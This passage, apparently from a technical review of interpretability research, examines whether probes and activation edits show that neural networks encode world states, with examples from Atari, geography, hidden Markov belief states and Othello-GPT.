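Measurements of physical systems raise the same problem. Floris Takens proved that 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are generally enough to reconstruct the state of a system with n variables, up to a smooth distortion. A researcher who finds such a reconstruction inside a network may therefore have found only a record of the network's recent inputs.

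### The same probe on pixels and on untrained networks

The direct check is to fit the same kind of probe to the raw input. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) did this for IRIS, a network that learns to simulate Atari games. One part of IRIS compresses each frame into 16 symbols, and a transformer then predicts the next symbols. In Breakout, a linear probe recovered the paddle's position from the transformer with an R² of 0.9994, but a probe on the raw pixels reached 0.9989, so this result is no evidence that the network worked out the position itself.

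By contrast, the ball's horizontal position had an R² of 0.85 in the transformer and −1.31 in the pixels. Most of that improvement came from the compression step, which already reached 0.83 before the transformer. Zhang's probes were probably overfitting, because they scored about −0.5 even on shuffled labels, and a probe with a suitable penalty on its weights should rarely do much worse than guessing the average. A better-fitted pixel probe might therefore close some of the gap.

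Another difficulty is that the input and the inner layer usually contain different numbers of values, and a probe given more values can fit more patterns. Comparing the trained network with an untrained copy avoids this problem, because the copy has the same size and design but random weights. Probes on untrained copies often do surprisingly well. In *Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision* (2026), a probe identified direction correctly 64.7 per cent of the time from a trained network and 54.7 per cent from an untrained one, against a baseline of 25 per cent. Training therefore accounted for about a quarter of the improvement over the baseline.

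Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain mathematically why a linear probe can succeed even on an untrained network. Given enough random features of an input, some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth function of that input. They generated data from two hidden numbers and fed the data to small networks of different widths. Once an untrained network had about 100 units, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly, as well as it did from a trained network.

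They therefore also ran the probe in reverse, predicting the activations from the hidden numbers and measuring how much of the activations' variation this explained. At 1,024 units, the reverse R² was 0.99 for a network trained with a penalty on large weights, 0.78 for one trained without it, and about 0.2 for an untrained one, although the ordinary probe scored about 1 on all three. The reverse score is a more direct test of compactness, since a high value means that the activations vary with the hidden numbers and little else. A low value is harder to interpret because, as Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge, a network that encoded the hidden numbers faithfully along a curved surface would also get one. In six pretrained image networks, they found more structure than random features would give, but much less than in their best simulated network.

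### The same activations with random labels

Researchers can also keep the activations and change the labels. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this for several state-tracking tasks, including parity, where the hidden variable is whether a running count is odd or even. The control assigned one input's whole sequence of labels to another input, which preserves anything that depends only on position. On parity, probes scored at least 99.97 per cent with the real labels and about 50 per cent with the swapped ones, so position and label frequencies cannot explain the result. The same control would expose the problem with zero-one-random strings that start from S0. Every string has the same sequence of states, so swapping the labels would change nothing, and the control probe would score as well as the real one.

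Shuffled labels are a weak check on the power of the probe, though, because they have no relation to the input, and even a probe that could compute parity by itself would fail on them. In their control task, Hewitt and Liang instead give each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and keep that tag wherever the word appears, so a probe can memorise the labels. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

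"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested part-of-speech probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real tags and 71.2 on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, so it was only 0.1 points better on the real tags but much better at memorising random ones. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units gave scores of 97.2 and 80.6.

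Selectivity can also change the comparison with an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang built one by putting random upper layers on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. A probe on this network predicted the real tags with 96.3 per cent accuracy, against 96.6 for ELMo's second layer, which makes training the upper layers seem almost useless. But the probe's selectivity was only 20.6 points on the random network, compared with 31.4 on ELMo's second layer. Word identity is harder to read from ELMo's second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on what the network has computed.

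The main objection is that control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that such a task mostly rewards memorising words, so it will be easy for any probe if word identity is easy to read from the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports this problem with a new probing method, which scored 74.48 per cent on random tags. That score made it look like the least selective method tested, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

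Selectivity can even be negative, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) found throughout the training of two Pythia language models when it probed for the distance between grammatically linked words. The random labels were easier for the probe to read because they depended only on the word, whereas the distance depends on the sentence. Low selectivity therefore doesn't show that the network lacks the variable, though high selectivity is useful evidence that a probe is not just memorising.

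### How many bits does the probe need?

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, score a probe by how much effort it takes to reach its accuracy. They imagine a sender who has the activations and the labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender has to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. A probe can shorten the message, but the bits needed to describe the probe count toward the total.

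In the version that is easier to run, called an online or prequential code, the sender transmits the first t₁ labels without any probe. Both sides then fit the same probe to those labels, use its predictions to encode the next block, refit it on everything sent so far, and continue. With K possible labels, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1 | its activations),

where pᵢ is the probe fitted to the first i blocks. If the activations have a simple relation to the labels, the probe finds it early and the later blocks cost little. The other version, a variational code, counts the bits in the probe's weights directly.

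Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The code lengths below are for the variational code, in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
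| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but encoding the random tags took far more bits. Of ten probe designs tested on that layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave a shorter code length for the real ones. The variational method also removes units the probe doesn't need. At layer 1 it left 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

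Code length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. In a second set of part-of-speech tests, replacing ELMo's upper layers with random ones reduced accuracy only from 97.8 to 95.7 per cent, but lengthened the online code from 192,000 to 294,000 bits.

These bits measure the length of a description of the labels given the activations, not the length of a description of the network itself. A network that relied on an enormous lookup table could therefore still score well if one of its layers happened to represent the latent state clearly.

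### The geography result with controls

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) used Gurnee and Tegmark's data on 39,585 places and fitted the same kind of probe to other representations of the place names. One was GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors learned from co-occurrence counts, averaged over the words in each name. Another was the input layer of the Llama-2-7B language model, before any processing of context. Barenholtz also calculated how accurately one could locate each place by guessing the average position of places in its country.

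| Source of the prediction | R², latitude | R², longitude | Correlation within countries, latitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Llama-2-7B, input layer | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 24 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Average position in the true country | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0 |

Fixed word vectors thus predict about half the variation in the coordinates. A probe on Llama-2 does much better, but its R² of 0.88 is weak evidence that the model has a map, because predicting a single position for each country would score higher. Within countries, where a map should help most, the predicted order of places matches the true order only weakly.

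Some of Llama-2's advantage comes from working out which place a name refers to. Barenholtz tested this with fixed vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which favours the vectors because each article already identifies its place. They scored 0.79 on both coordinates, compared with 0.89 and 0.90 for Llama-2 on the same places. Llama-2's median error was also much smaller, at 758 kilometres compared with 2,448.

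To see how much the two kinds of representation share, Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear function of the word vectors could predict. The probes' R² fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variation in random directions, or using word vectors that belonged to the wrong places, made almost no difference. When Barenholtz held out whole continents while fitting the probes, the probes for every representation, including Llama-2's, did worse on the missing continent than guessing the average position.

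Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn superficial statistics or a more coherent picture of the world, and took their probes as evidence for the second. Barenholtz concludes that the probes cannot distinguish between the two. That seems right, but the controls don't show that Llama-2 has only word associations. When Barenholtz removed country identity from Llama-2's activations and fitted a new probe, the correlation with latitude within countries was 0.55, and it was still 0.46 after also removing what the word vectors could explain. So Llama-2 encodes some local geography that these word vectors lack. That geography could have come from richer word statistics, and Barenholtz proposes testing places whose described location differs from what their names and neighbours suggest.

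## Do networks track the hidden states of a known random process, and do they do so economically?

A hidden Markov model gives experimenters an exact standard that the geography probes lacked. They can calculate what an ideal observer would believe about the hidden state after any string of symbols, and compare that belief with a network's activations.

### Updating a belief

A hidden Markov model has a table of probabilities T⁽ˣ⁾ for each symbol x. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that the machine, starting in state i, emits x and moves to state j. An ideal observer knows these tables and holds a belief η about the current state, which is a list of probabilities, one for each state, that sum to 1. When symbol x arrives, the belief becomes

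η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. The multiplication adds up, for each state, the probabilities of all the ways the machine could have emitted x and ended there. The division makes the results sum to 1.

Suppose an observer starts watching the zero-one-random machine at an unknown point in its cycle, so the belief over S0, S1 and SR is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the first symbol is a 1, it cannot have come from S0, which only emits 0. S1 always emits a 1 and moves to SR, which adds 1/3 to SR. SR emits a 1 half the time and returns to S0, which adds 1/6 to S0. Rescaling (1/6, 0, 1/3) gives (1/3, 0, 2/3). If the next symbol is also a 1, the machine must have been in SR and must now be in S0. The belief is then (1, 0, 0), and the observer knows the state at every later step.

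This observer can hold seven different beliefs, four uncertain and three certain, and becomes certain of the state within three symbols. Different beliefs can give the same prediction for the next symbol. After 01 the machine is certainly in SR, and after 10 it is equally likely to be in S0 or S1, but in both cases the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

Shai and colleagues drew the starting state at random for every training string, so a symbol's position no longer reveals the state, as it did when every string began at S0.

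### Why predicting can take more than generating

The zero-one-random machine has three states, but an observer needs seven beliefs to track it. The gap can be much larger. In the interview *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, Shai and Riechers tell Filan that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same data, and that the smallest model that generates the data is often smaller than the smallest one that predicts it. A predictor has to distinguish any two histories that imply different futures. Belief updating is itself a hidden Markov model with beliefs as its states, and it may have infinitely many of them.

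The standard example is a three-state process called Mess3. In Shai and colleagues' version, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits its new state's symbol (A, B or C) with probability 0.85 and each other symbol with probability 0.075. An observer who starts out believing the three states are equally likely assigns them probabilities of (0.85, 0.075, 0.075) after seeing an A. These become about (0.975, 0.013, 0.013) after AA, and about (0.355, 0.593, 0.052) after AB. Since every state can emit every symbol, the observer never becomes certain of the state, and longer sequences keep producing new beliefs.

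A belief over three states is a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state. Reading an A moves every point of the triangle into a smaller, distorted triangle at the A corner, and B and C do the same at their corners. Repeating these three moves in every possible order produces copies within copies, so the set of possible beliefs is a fractal.

An infinite set of beliefs can still have a short description. For example, two numbers and the symmetry of the three states fully determine the Mess3 process, and one formula produces every belief.

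### Fitting the beliefs to the residual stream

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream on Mess3 strings of ten symbols. They then ran it on every possible input and used unregularized linear regression to fit a probe from the final layer's activations to the exact beliefs. The fitted points reproduced the fractal in fine detail, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

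They ran three controls. The fractal appeared gradually over training, so the network's design alone doesn't explain it. When they fitted the regression to 20 per cent of the inputs, it worked about as well on the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle, so projecting 64 dimensions onto two doesn't produce a fractal from arbitrary labels.

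The control does not rule out memorisation by the network. The inputs were held out only from the regression, and the network had already seen them in training, which used 64 freshly generated strings at each of a million steps. Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained networks of the same design and reports that they have about 142,000 parameters (*Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*). At the 3.5 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, the network could store about 17 bits for each of the 29,524 possible histories of up to nine symbols, enough for a rough table of predictions.

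Testing a network on strings longer than those it was trained on is a better check. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) trained a transformer with 2.68 million parameters on strings of 20 symbols from hidden Markov models, then ran it on strings up to 2.5 times as long. The uncertainty of its predictions stayed close to that of the exact observer. A network that had only memorized whole training strings would fail this test, but one that used only the most recent symbols might pass, because older symbols usually have little effect on the correct prediction.

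The comparison with an untrained network is less favourable. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on three versions of a four-state process that differ in how clearly the symbols reveal the state. A linear probe then predicted the exact beliefs separately from the trained activations, the activations of an untrained copy, and the last four symbols. The errors below are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far one set of probabilities is from another and equal 0 for a perfect match.

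| How clearly symbols reveal the state | Belief error, trained | Belief error, untrained | Belief error, last four symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Moderately | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Barely | 0.00294 | 0.00293 | 0.00040 |

The probe on the trained network had an R² of up to 0.925, but training had hardly improved that score, and a probe on the raw symbols did better in every version. These networks were trained far less than the Mess3 network. They were trained on 1,200 strings, and training stopped once their loss was within 0.02 nats (about 0.03 bits) per symbol of the best possible. Shai and colleagues saw their error fall during training, but their controls did not include a probe on the raw symbols.

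X also tested whether the activations reflect the rules for moving between states, which a belief probe does not measure. It clustered the activations into four groups, matched the groups to the four states, and estimated the transition probabilities from the moves between groups. With clear symbols, the error was 0.114 for the trained network and 0.120 for the untrained one, compared with 0.359 for random groups. With moderately clear symbols, the trained network did better, at 0.221 against 0.271, and this is the only version that gives evidence that training added information about the transitions. With the least clear symbols, neither network did better than random groups.

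### Beliefs that predict the same next symbol

Mess3 has another weakness as a test. The probability that the next symbol is A equals 0.114 + 0.659 times the probability that the machine is in A's state, and the same holds for B and C. The triangle of beliefs is therefore an enlarged copy of the triangle of next-symbol predictions. Any network that predicts well must carry those predictions to its output in some form, so finding the fractal does not show that the network also represents hidden states.

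Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. It has five hidden states and 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. They fitted the beliefs to the activations as before and measured the distance between each pair of fitted beliefs. These distances correlated more closely with the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) than with the distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31).

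The comparison somewhat favours the beliefs, because the regression fitted its projection to them. But if the activations had contained only next-symbol predictions, no projection could have separated beliefs that give the same prediction. As with the walker's middle positions, a network needs these distinctions to predict later symbols.

The regression failed on each layer alone and worked only when Shai and colleagues joined the activations of all the layers into one list. They had expected the final layer to lose some distinctions, since it only has to predict the next symbol. Some of the improvement may come from the extra values, because the joined list gives the regression at least 256 of them and this process can produce at most 512 different ten-bit strings. But the fitting error fell as the network's predictions improved, which suggests that training also contributed.

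The encoding need not be linear. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer for this process, with hand-chosen weights, that predicts perfectly even though its beliefs are not a linear function of its activations. So a failed linear probe would not show that a network lacks the beliefs.

### How attention approximates the update

The belief after each symbol depends on the belief after the previous one. A transformer's attention heads, which move information between positions, instead handle all positions at once. At each position, a head adds up vectors from that position and earlier ones, each multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1. Each vector depends only on the contents of its own position. Simplex, the research organisation that Shai and Riechers founded, describes this mismatch as the puzzle behind its next study.

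Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a belief would look like if it had to be a sum of this kind:

P(state now) + Σₛ [P(state now | symbol at position s) − P(state now)].

The sum starts with the observer's belief before seeing any symbols and adds a correction for each symbol, calculated as though it were the only one seen. In Mess3, if the machine moves to each of the other two states with probability x, a symbol's correction is multiplied by 1 − 3x for each step further back the symbol occurred.

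For example, let x be 0.15 and let each state emit its own symbol with probability 0.6. After AAA, the exact belief in A's state is 0.79, while the sum gives 0.83. If the As continue, the exact belief levels off at 0.82, but the sum rises to 0.93, because each new A adds a full correction even when earlier As have already raised the belief.

Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on Mess3 and examined the activations after each of the layer's two steps. After the first step, attention, the activations formed a fractal that closely resembled the one from the formula but differed from the fractal of exact beliefs. The vectors that the head added pointed in three directions, one for each symbol, towards the corners of a triangle. The attention weights shrank with distance at the predicted rate and hardly depended on which symbols appeared. After the second step, a small network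 (the MLP) that processes each position separately, the activations matched the exact beliefs.

The formula also predicts that a single head will fail when x is greater than 1/3. In that case 1 − 3x is negative, so the corrections should alternate in sign from one position to the next, which a single head cannot produce because its weights cannot be negative. One-head networks did form an incomplete version of the belief geometry and made worse predictions. Two-head networks succeeded, with one head pushing towards a corner and the other pushing away from it. This is stronger evidence about the mechanism than a resemblance between two fractals, since few other accounts would predict that a change in x requires a second head.

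The match after attention was best when each state emitted its own symbol with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and it gradually worsened outside that range. The original Mess3 uses 0.85. At that value, the "probability" of A's state in the sum after the sequence AA is 1.29, so the later steps have much more to correct.

The separate corrections also help explain the *Markovian Circuit Tracing* results. Their sum is a linear function of the raw symbols, so where it is close to the exact belief, a linear probe can recover most of the belief from the last few symbols without a trained network. A trained network has to add the difference between the sum and the exact belief.

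The results only partly answer whether the network's computation has a short description. Three directions and one rate of decay describe nearly everything the attention head does on these data. Piotrowski and colleagues say only that the MLP smoothly stretches and compresses one fractal into the other, and they leave the mathematical form of this transformation open.

### Training for longer

If a network gradually learned the exact update rule, its activations should keep approaching the exact beliefs. Farrugia-Roberts trained 16 networks on Mess3 for 10 million steps, ten times as long as Shai and colleagues had. The prediction loss above the unavoidable minimum and the error of a linear belief probe both fell steadily, each roughly following a power law in the number of steps.

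Training of one network continued to 100 million steps. Its probe error fell until some point between 30 and 50 million steps, then rose and seemed to level off. A transformer of finite size cannot compute the exact beliefs for this process, so it may approach other activations that it can produce. Suppose these differ from an encoding of the exact beliefs by a small offset δ. While the network is far from both, approaching one looks the same as approaching the other. Later it may pass close to the exact beliefs, so the error dips before the squared error settles at ‖δ‖².

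Farrugia-Roberts devised this account after seeing the error rise but before it levelled off, so the levelling-off confirmed a prediction. But a simple version of the account didn't fit the measured curve, and only one network was trained for that long. If the account is right, even after very long training the network still only approximates the belief update, though well, and the approximation depends partly on the transformer's design.

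The probe with the lowest error is also not always the best guide to what the network is using. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) changed the original Mess3 network's activations so that the probe would read a different belief, then checked whether the network's predictions changed as that belief required. A probe fitted with ordinary regression recovered the beliefs with an error of only 0.00009, but changing the activations along its directions had virtually no effect on the predictions.

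The formula for the regression weights explains this. Along each principal direction of the activations, ordinary regression gives a weight of

covariance with the belief / variance of the activations.

If the activations barely vary along a direction, even a tiny covariance with the probe's target gives that direction a very large weight. In the Mess3 network, one direction with almost no variance accounted for 91.5 per cent of the probe's squared weight. A tiny change along it can alter the probe's reading without affecting the network's output. Testing on held-out strings did not reveal the problem because they contained the same covariance.

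Ridge regression adds a constant to the variance in the formula, which keeps these weights small. A ridge probe recovered the beliefs less accurately, with an error of 0.004, but steering with it changed the predictions nearly as the beliefs required, and the error of the steered predictions fell from 0.214 to 0.002. Emneby and colleagues fitted each probe only to the beliefs, but they chose the constant by how well steering worked. So the network does use something close to the beliefs, but the fractal is visibly distorted in the directions it uses. The near-perfect picture from ordinary regression partly reflects information that has no effect on the output.

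A related experiment in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) involved several variables with a shared hidden cause. Increasing the belief along the coordinate that encodes it shifted the predictions for more than one unobserved variable, in line with Bayes's rule. Such interventions do not work in every network. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) tested the language model OLMo-2-1B on strings from hidden Markov models. A probe recovered the exact beliefs well, but replacing the whole residual stream at the probed point did not steer the output.

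### Five machines in one stream of symbols

Beliefs over n states can vary in n − 1 dimensions, so beliefs over three states fit in a plane. Shai and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that for a board game or natural language, n − 1 would exceed the width of the residual stream. A network could therefore track beliefs about such data only in compressed form. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) looks for beliefs in text, but it is for processes with a known generator that researchers can say in advance what good compression would look like.

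Consider two independent machines with two states each. Suppose the belief is 0.9 that the first machine is in its first state and 0.8 that the second machine is in its first state. The beliefs about the four combinations of states are then 0.72, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.02. A general belief about four combinations needs three numbers, but here 0.9 and 0.8 are enough to recalculate all four. A network could keep one list of beliefs about the combinations (a joint encoding), or track each machine separately (a factored encoding). If machine n has dₙ states, the two encodings need

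joint: d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N − 1 dimensions,
factored: (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1) dimensions.

The factored encoding loses nothing as long as each new symbol can update the belief about every machine separately.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five independent machines side by side. Three were Mess3 processes and two were "Bloch walks", whose state is also three-dimensional but does not consist of ordinary probabilities. Each combination of the five machines' outputs had its own token, giving 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 tokens. The transformer saw only the token numbers, so nothing in the input showed that tokens 11 and 347, for instance, shared a Mess3 symbol. A joint encoding of beliefs about the machines' states needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while a factored one needs 5 × 2 = 10.

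A network could not have memorised every possible history in this experiment, because the training strings were eight tokens long and there are about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ possible seven-token histories.

Shai and colleagues counted dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most. They counted how many directions accounted for 95 per cent of the variance. By this measure, a factored encoding needs 10 directions and a joint encoding needs 135. The transformer used about 100 before training and 11 after. Linear regression recovered the beliefs about all five machines.

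The residual stream in the main experiment had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint encoding. The more informative run had 480 dimensions, easily enough for the joint encoding, and the network still used close to the number that the factored encoding needs. Using strings of 33 and 101 tokens also made little difference.

### Separate directions for separate machines

Shai and colleagues tested whether each machine has its own directions, since a low total does not show this. For each machine, they varied its output while holding the other four fixed, subtracted the average activation for each fixed setting, and found the directions in which the remaining activation varied.

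If the five sets of directions are separate, the dimension counts for the individual machines should add up to the count for all the data together. Before training, the sum was far larger than the combined count, so the machines shared many directions. After training, the sum was 14 and the combined count was 12. This is weaker evidence than Shai and colleagues suggest, because dimensions also add up when directions differ without being perpendicular. Two lines that cross at ten degrees span a plane, just as two perpendicular lines do.

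Their other measure does test for right angles, equaling 0 when two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 when the smaller set lies inside the larger. It fell sharply during training for all ten pairs of machines, but only for each machine's two main directions. Those two directions also reproduced most of the machine's belief geometry. The Bloch walks spread over up to four directions each, so the separation is approximate.

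The division into machines was already visible in the network's first step, which assigns each token a fixed vector. These 432 vectors were random before training. After training, they varied appreciably in only about 12 dimensions, the number expected if each machine's symbols had their own vectors and each token's vector were the sum of five of these, one from each machine. That scheme needs 17 vectors instead of 432. This structure is the experiment's clearest sign of compactness, because it concerns something the network stores as well as the activations it computes.

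In a further test, the machines formed a chain in which each machine's rules depended on the symbols from earlier machines. The machines were no longer independent, but a new token still updated the belief about each one separately, so a factored encoding still lost no information. The network again used about 10 dimensions.

### When the small encoding predicts worse

Shai and colleagues then made the factored encoding inaccurate on purpose. They replaced each token with a random one with probability ε. If a token contains a symbol that is very unlikely for the first machine, the whole token is more likely to be noise, so it is weaker evidence about the other four machines. The beliefs about the machines then depend on one another, and tracking each machine separately loses information that would improve the predictions.

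At every noise level, even when noise replaced half of the tokens, the network's activations shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They later expanded into more dimensions, and expanded further when there was more noise. With up to 5 per cent noise, the final network differed little from the one trained on clean data. With 10 per cent or more, it used noticeably more dimensions, but its activations still looked more like a factored encoding than a joint one.

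Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards factored encodings, even when these make predictions somewhat less accurate. The small encoding appears first in training, which is good evidence that it is easier to learn but weaker evidence that the network is biased towards it over a better one. Early in training a network predicts poorly whatever it encodes, and it may learn the ten factored dimensions first because they improve prediction the most. Learning the most useful directions first would favour small encodings whenever training stops early, but it would not stop a network from becoming more accurate with further training.

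The bias does not seem to depend on attention. Shai and colleagues also trained recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a single list of numbers forward. These networks also avoided the joint encoding, though they tended to use more dimensions than the transformer when they had room. With 32 numbers, a simple recurrent network needed 10 dimensions for 95 per cent of the variance, as the transformer did. With 64 numbers, it needed about 16. LSTMs, a more elaborate kind of recurrent network, needed more than 10 even with 32 numbers. With 256 numbers, enough for the whole joint encoding, the simple recurrent network was still much closer to the factored one.

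### What a count of dimensions measures

Shai and colleagues' count of 11 dimensions rules out a full joint encoding in the layer they measured, but such an encoding may never have been likely in the final layer. A transformer turns its last activations into one score per token, and these scores act as logarithms of probabilities. When the five machines are independent, a token's probability is the product of five probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. Perfect scores therefore vary in at most 12 dimensions, two for each Mess3 process and three for each Bloch walk. A network that carried only its next-token predictions to the last layer would have about the same count.

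This is hard to settle with these machines because, as Shai and colleagues note, the belief about each machine and the prediction for its next symbol determine each other in these data. Five machines like the one that emits two random bits and their exclusive or would be a harder test, since many different beliefs about them give the same next-symbol prediction. The vectors at the first step are better evidence of factoring than those in the final layer, because the form of the output does not directly determine how a network stores its inputs.

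The number of dimensions also doesn't measure the number of bits. Mess3 has infinitely many beliefs, which all lie in a plane, but a lookup table with millions of rows could also give its answers as points in a plane. Conversely, an encoding can span more dimensions without containing more information. The joint encoding of two independent machines spans three dimensions, but its points lie on a curved surface, so two numbers are enough to locate any of them. It contains no more information than the factored encoding, but principal component analysis gives it a higher dimension because the method counts the straight directions needed to contain the points.

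The 95 per cent threshold is also a choice, though Shai and colleagues report that thresholds between 90 and 99 per cent lead to similar conclusions. Variance is only a rough guide to importance. In a test on birth years in the language model Llama-2-7B, Emneby and colleagues found that the best direction for steering had little overlap with the activations' main component, whose variance was about 6,700 times larger. A variance threshold could therefore exclude directions that matter to the output and include some that don't.

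The count omits the rule that updates the beliefs. Tables for updating the five machines' beliefs separately contain 153 numbers in total. Written out entry by entry, the same rule for the joint belief needs a 243 × 243 table for each of the 432 tokens, or about 25.5 million numbers. A factored encoding makes the short version possible because each machine's belief can be updated without using the others. But a network could hold beliefs in ten dimensions and still compute them with a different local rule for each kind of history, and those rules could take far more than 153 numbers to write down.

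## Does a network use the state it encodes, or a collection of local rules?

Steering the Mess3 beliefs tested whether a network uses a state it encodes. The test edits the state without changing the input and checks whether the output fits the edit. Board games suit this method because the rules determine which moves are legal in any position, so a researcher can predict how an edit should change the output. An edit that works satisfies the "causal" criterion, but it doesn't show whether the network computed the state with one short general rule or thousands of local ones.

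### Othello as a generator

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A new disc must trap one or more opposing discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. Black can open at E3, for example, which turns the white disc on E4 black. White can reply at D3, which turns D4 white. A game lasts at most 60 moves because only 60 squares start empty.

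*MetaOthello* (2026), a study of Othello variants, defines such a game by a starting board, an update rule U that gives the next board from the current board and a move, and a validation rule V that gives the legal moves on a board. All three fit in a short program. Unlike an observer of Mess3, anyone who knows the rules and sees every move can be certain of the board. But working it out takes many steps, because a square can change colour many times and a move can flip discs several squares away.

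In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The input contained only a token for each square played, with nothing to show that C4 is next to C5 or that there was a board. In new games, the move the network ranked most probable was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training.

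The network cannot have stored its training games. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports that it has 25.3 million parameters. At about 3.5 bits per parameter, it could hold 89 million bits, or 4.4 bits per game, which is enough to record the first two moves of each game but not the third. Li and colleagues also trained a network without any of the games that open at C5, a quarter of the game tree, and its error rate was only 0.02 per cent. But a network that used local rules could also pass this test, because games that open at C5 soon contain the same short lines of discs as other games.

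### Editing the board

Linear probes that labelled each square black, white or empty were wrong at least 20.4 per cent of the time on the trained network, not much better than the 26.7 per cent error on an untrained copy. Adding a hidden layer to the probes cut the error to 1.7 per cent on the trained network, but only to about 25 per cent on the untrained one. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Melanie Mitchell objects that such a probe could decode a compressed record of the moves and work out the board by itself. The high error on the untrained copy partly answers this objection, because that copy also carries a record of the moves, but training might make the record easier to decode.

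Li and colleagues therefore edited the network's encoding of the board. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for one square changed colour, then let the network finish computing. If the altered board allowed N moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted as errors any illegal moves among them and any legal moves missing from them. Across 1,000 positions, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On a second set of 1,000 boards, which no legal game can reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is more impressive because no sequence of moves in training could have led to those boards.

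Editing one layer was not enough. In one example, Li and colleagues changed a disc's encoded colour at one layer and the next layer changed it back, so they repeated the edit at five successive layers. Apparently several layers help encode the same square.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes had failed because they labelled discs as black or white. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players and encodes each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move. Linear probes reached 99.6 per cent accuracy with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with 75.0 per cent for the best probe using black and white.

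The choice of labels matters because a linear probe can add activations but cannot multiply them. Suppose one activation is +1 when a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") and −1 when it belongs to the opponent ("yours"), and another is +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The disc's colour is the product of the two, so a linear probe could not recover it from them, even though they determine it exactly.

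The control on an untrained network was weak in this study. It scored at most 37 per cent, well below the 61.8 per cent that comes from guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game, so the control probe was probably badly fitted. The edits are better evidence. Nanda and colleagues simply added a multiple of the probe's direction p to the activations x at each layer:

x′ = x + αp,

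where α sets the size of the change. Changing a disc's owner this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. Adding one fixed direction leaves less room for unintended changes than adjusting the activations until a non-linear probe gives the desired answer.

### Which half of the generator do the edits test?

The edits test whether the network applies something like V, the rule for legal moves, to the board it encodes. They provide little evidence about U, the rule for updating the board. Li and colleagues edited activations only at the latest move, so the network could respond correctly regardless of how it had computed the board.

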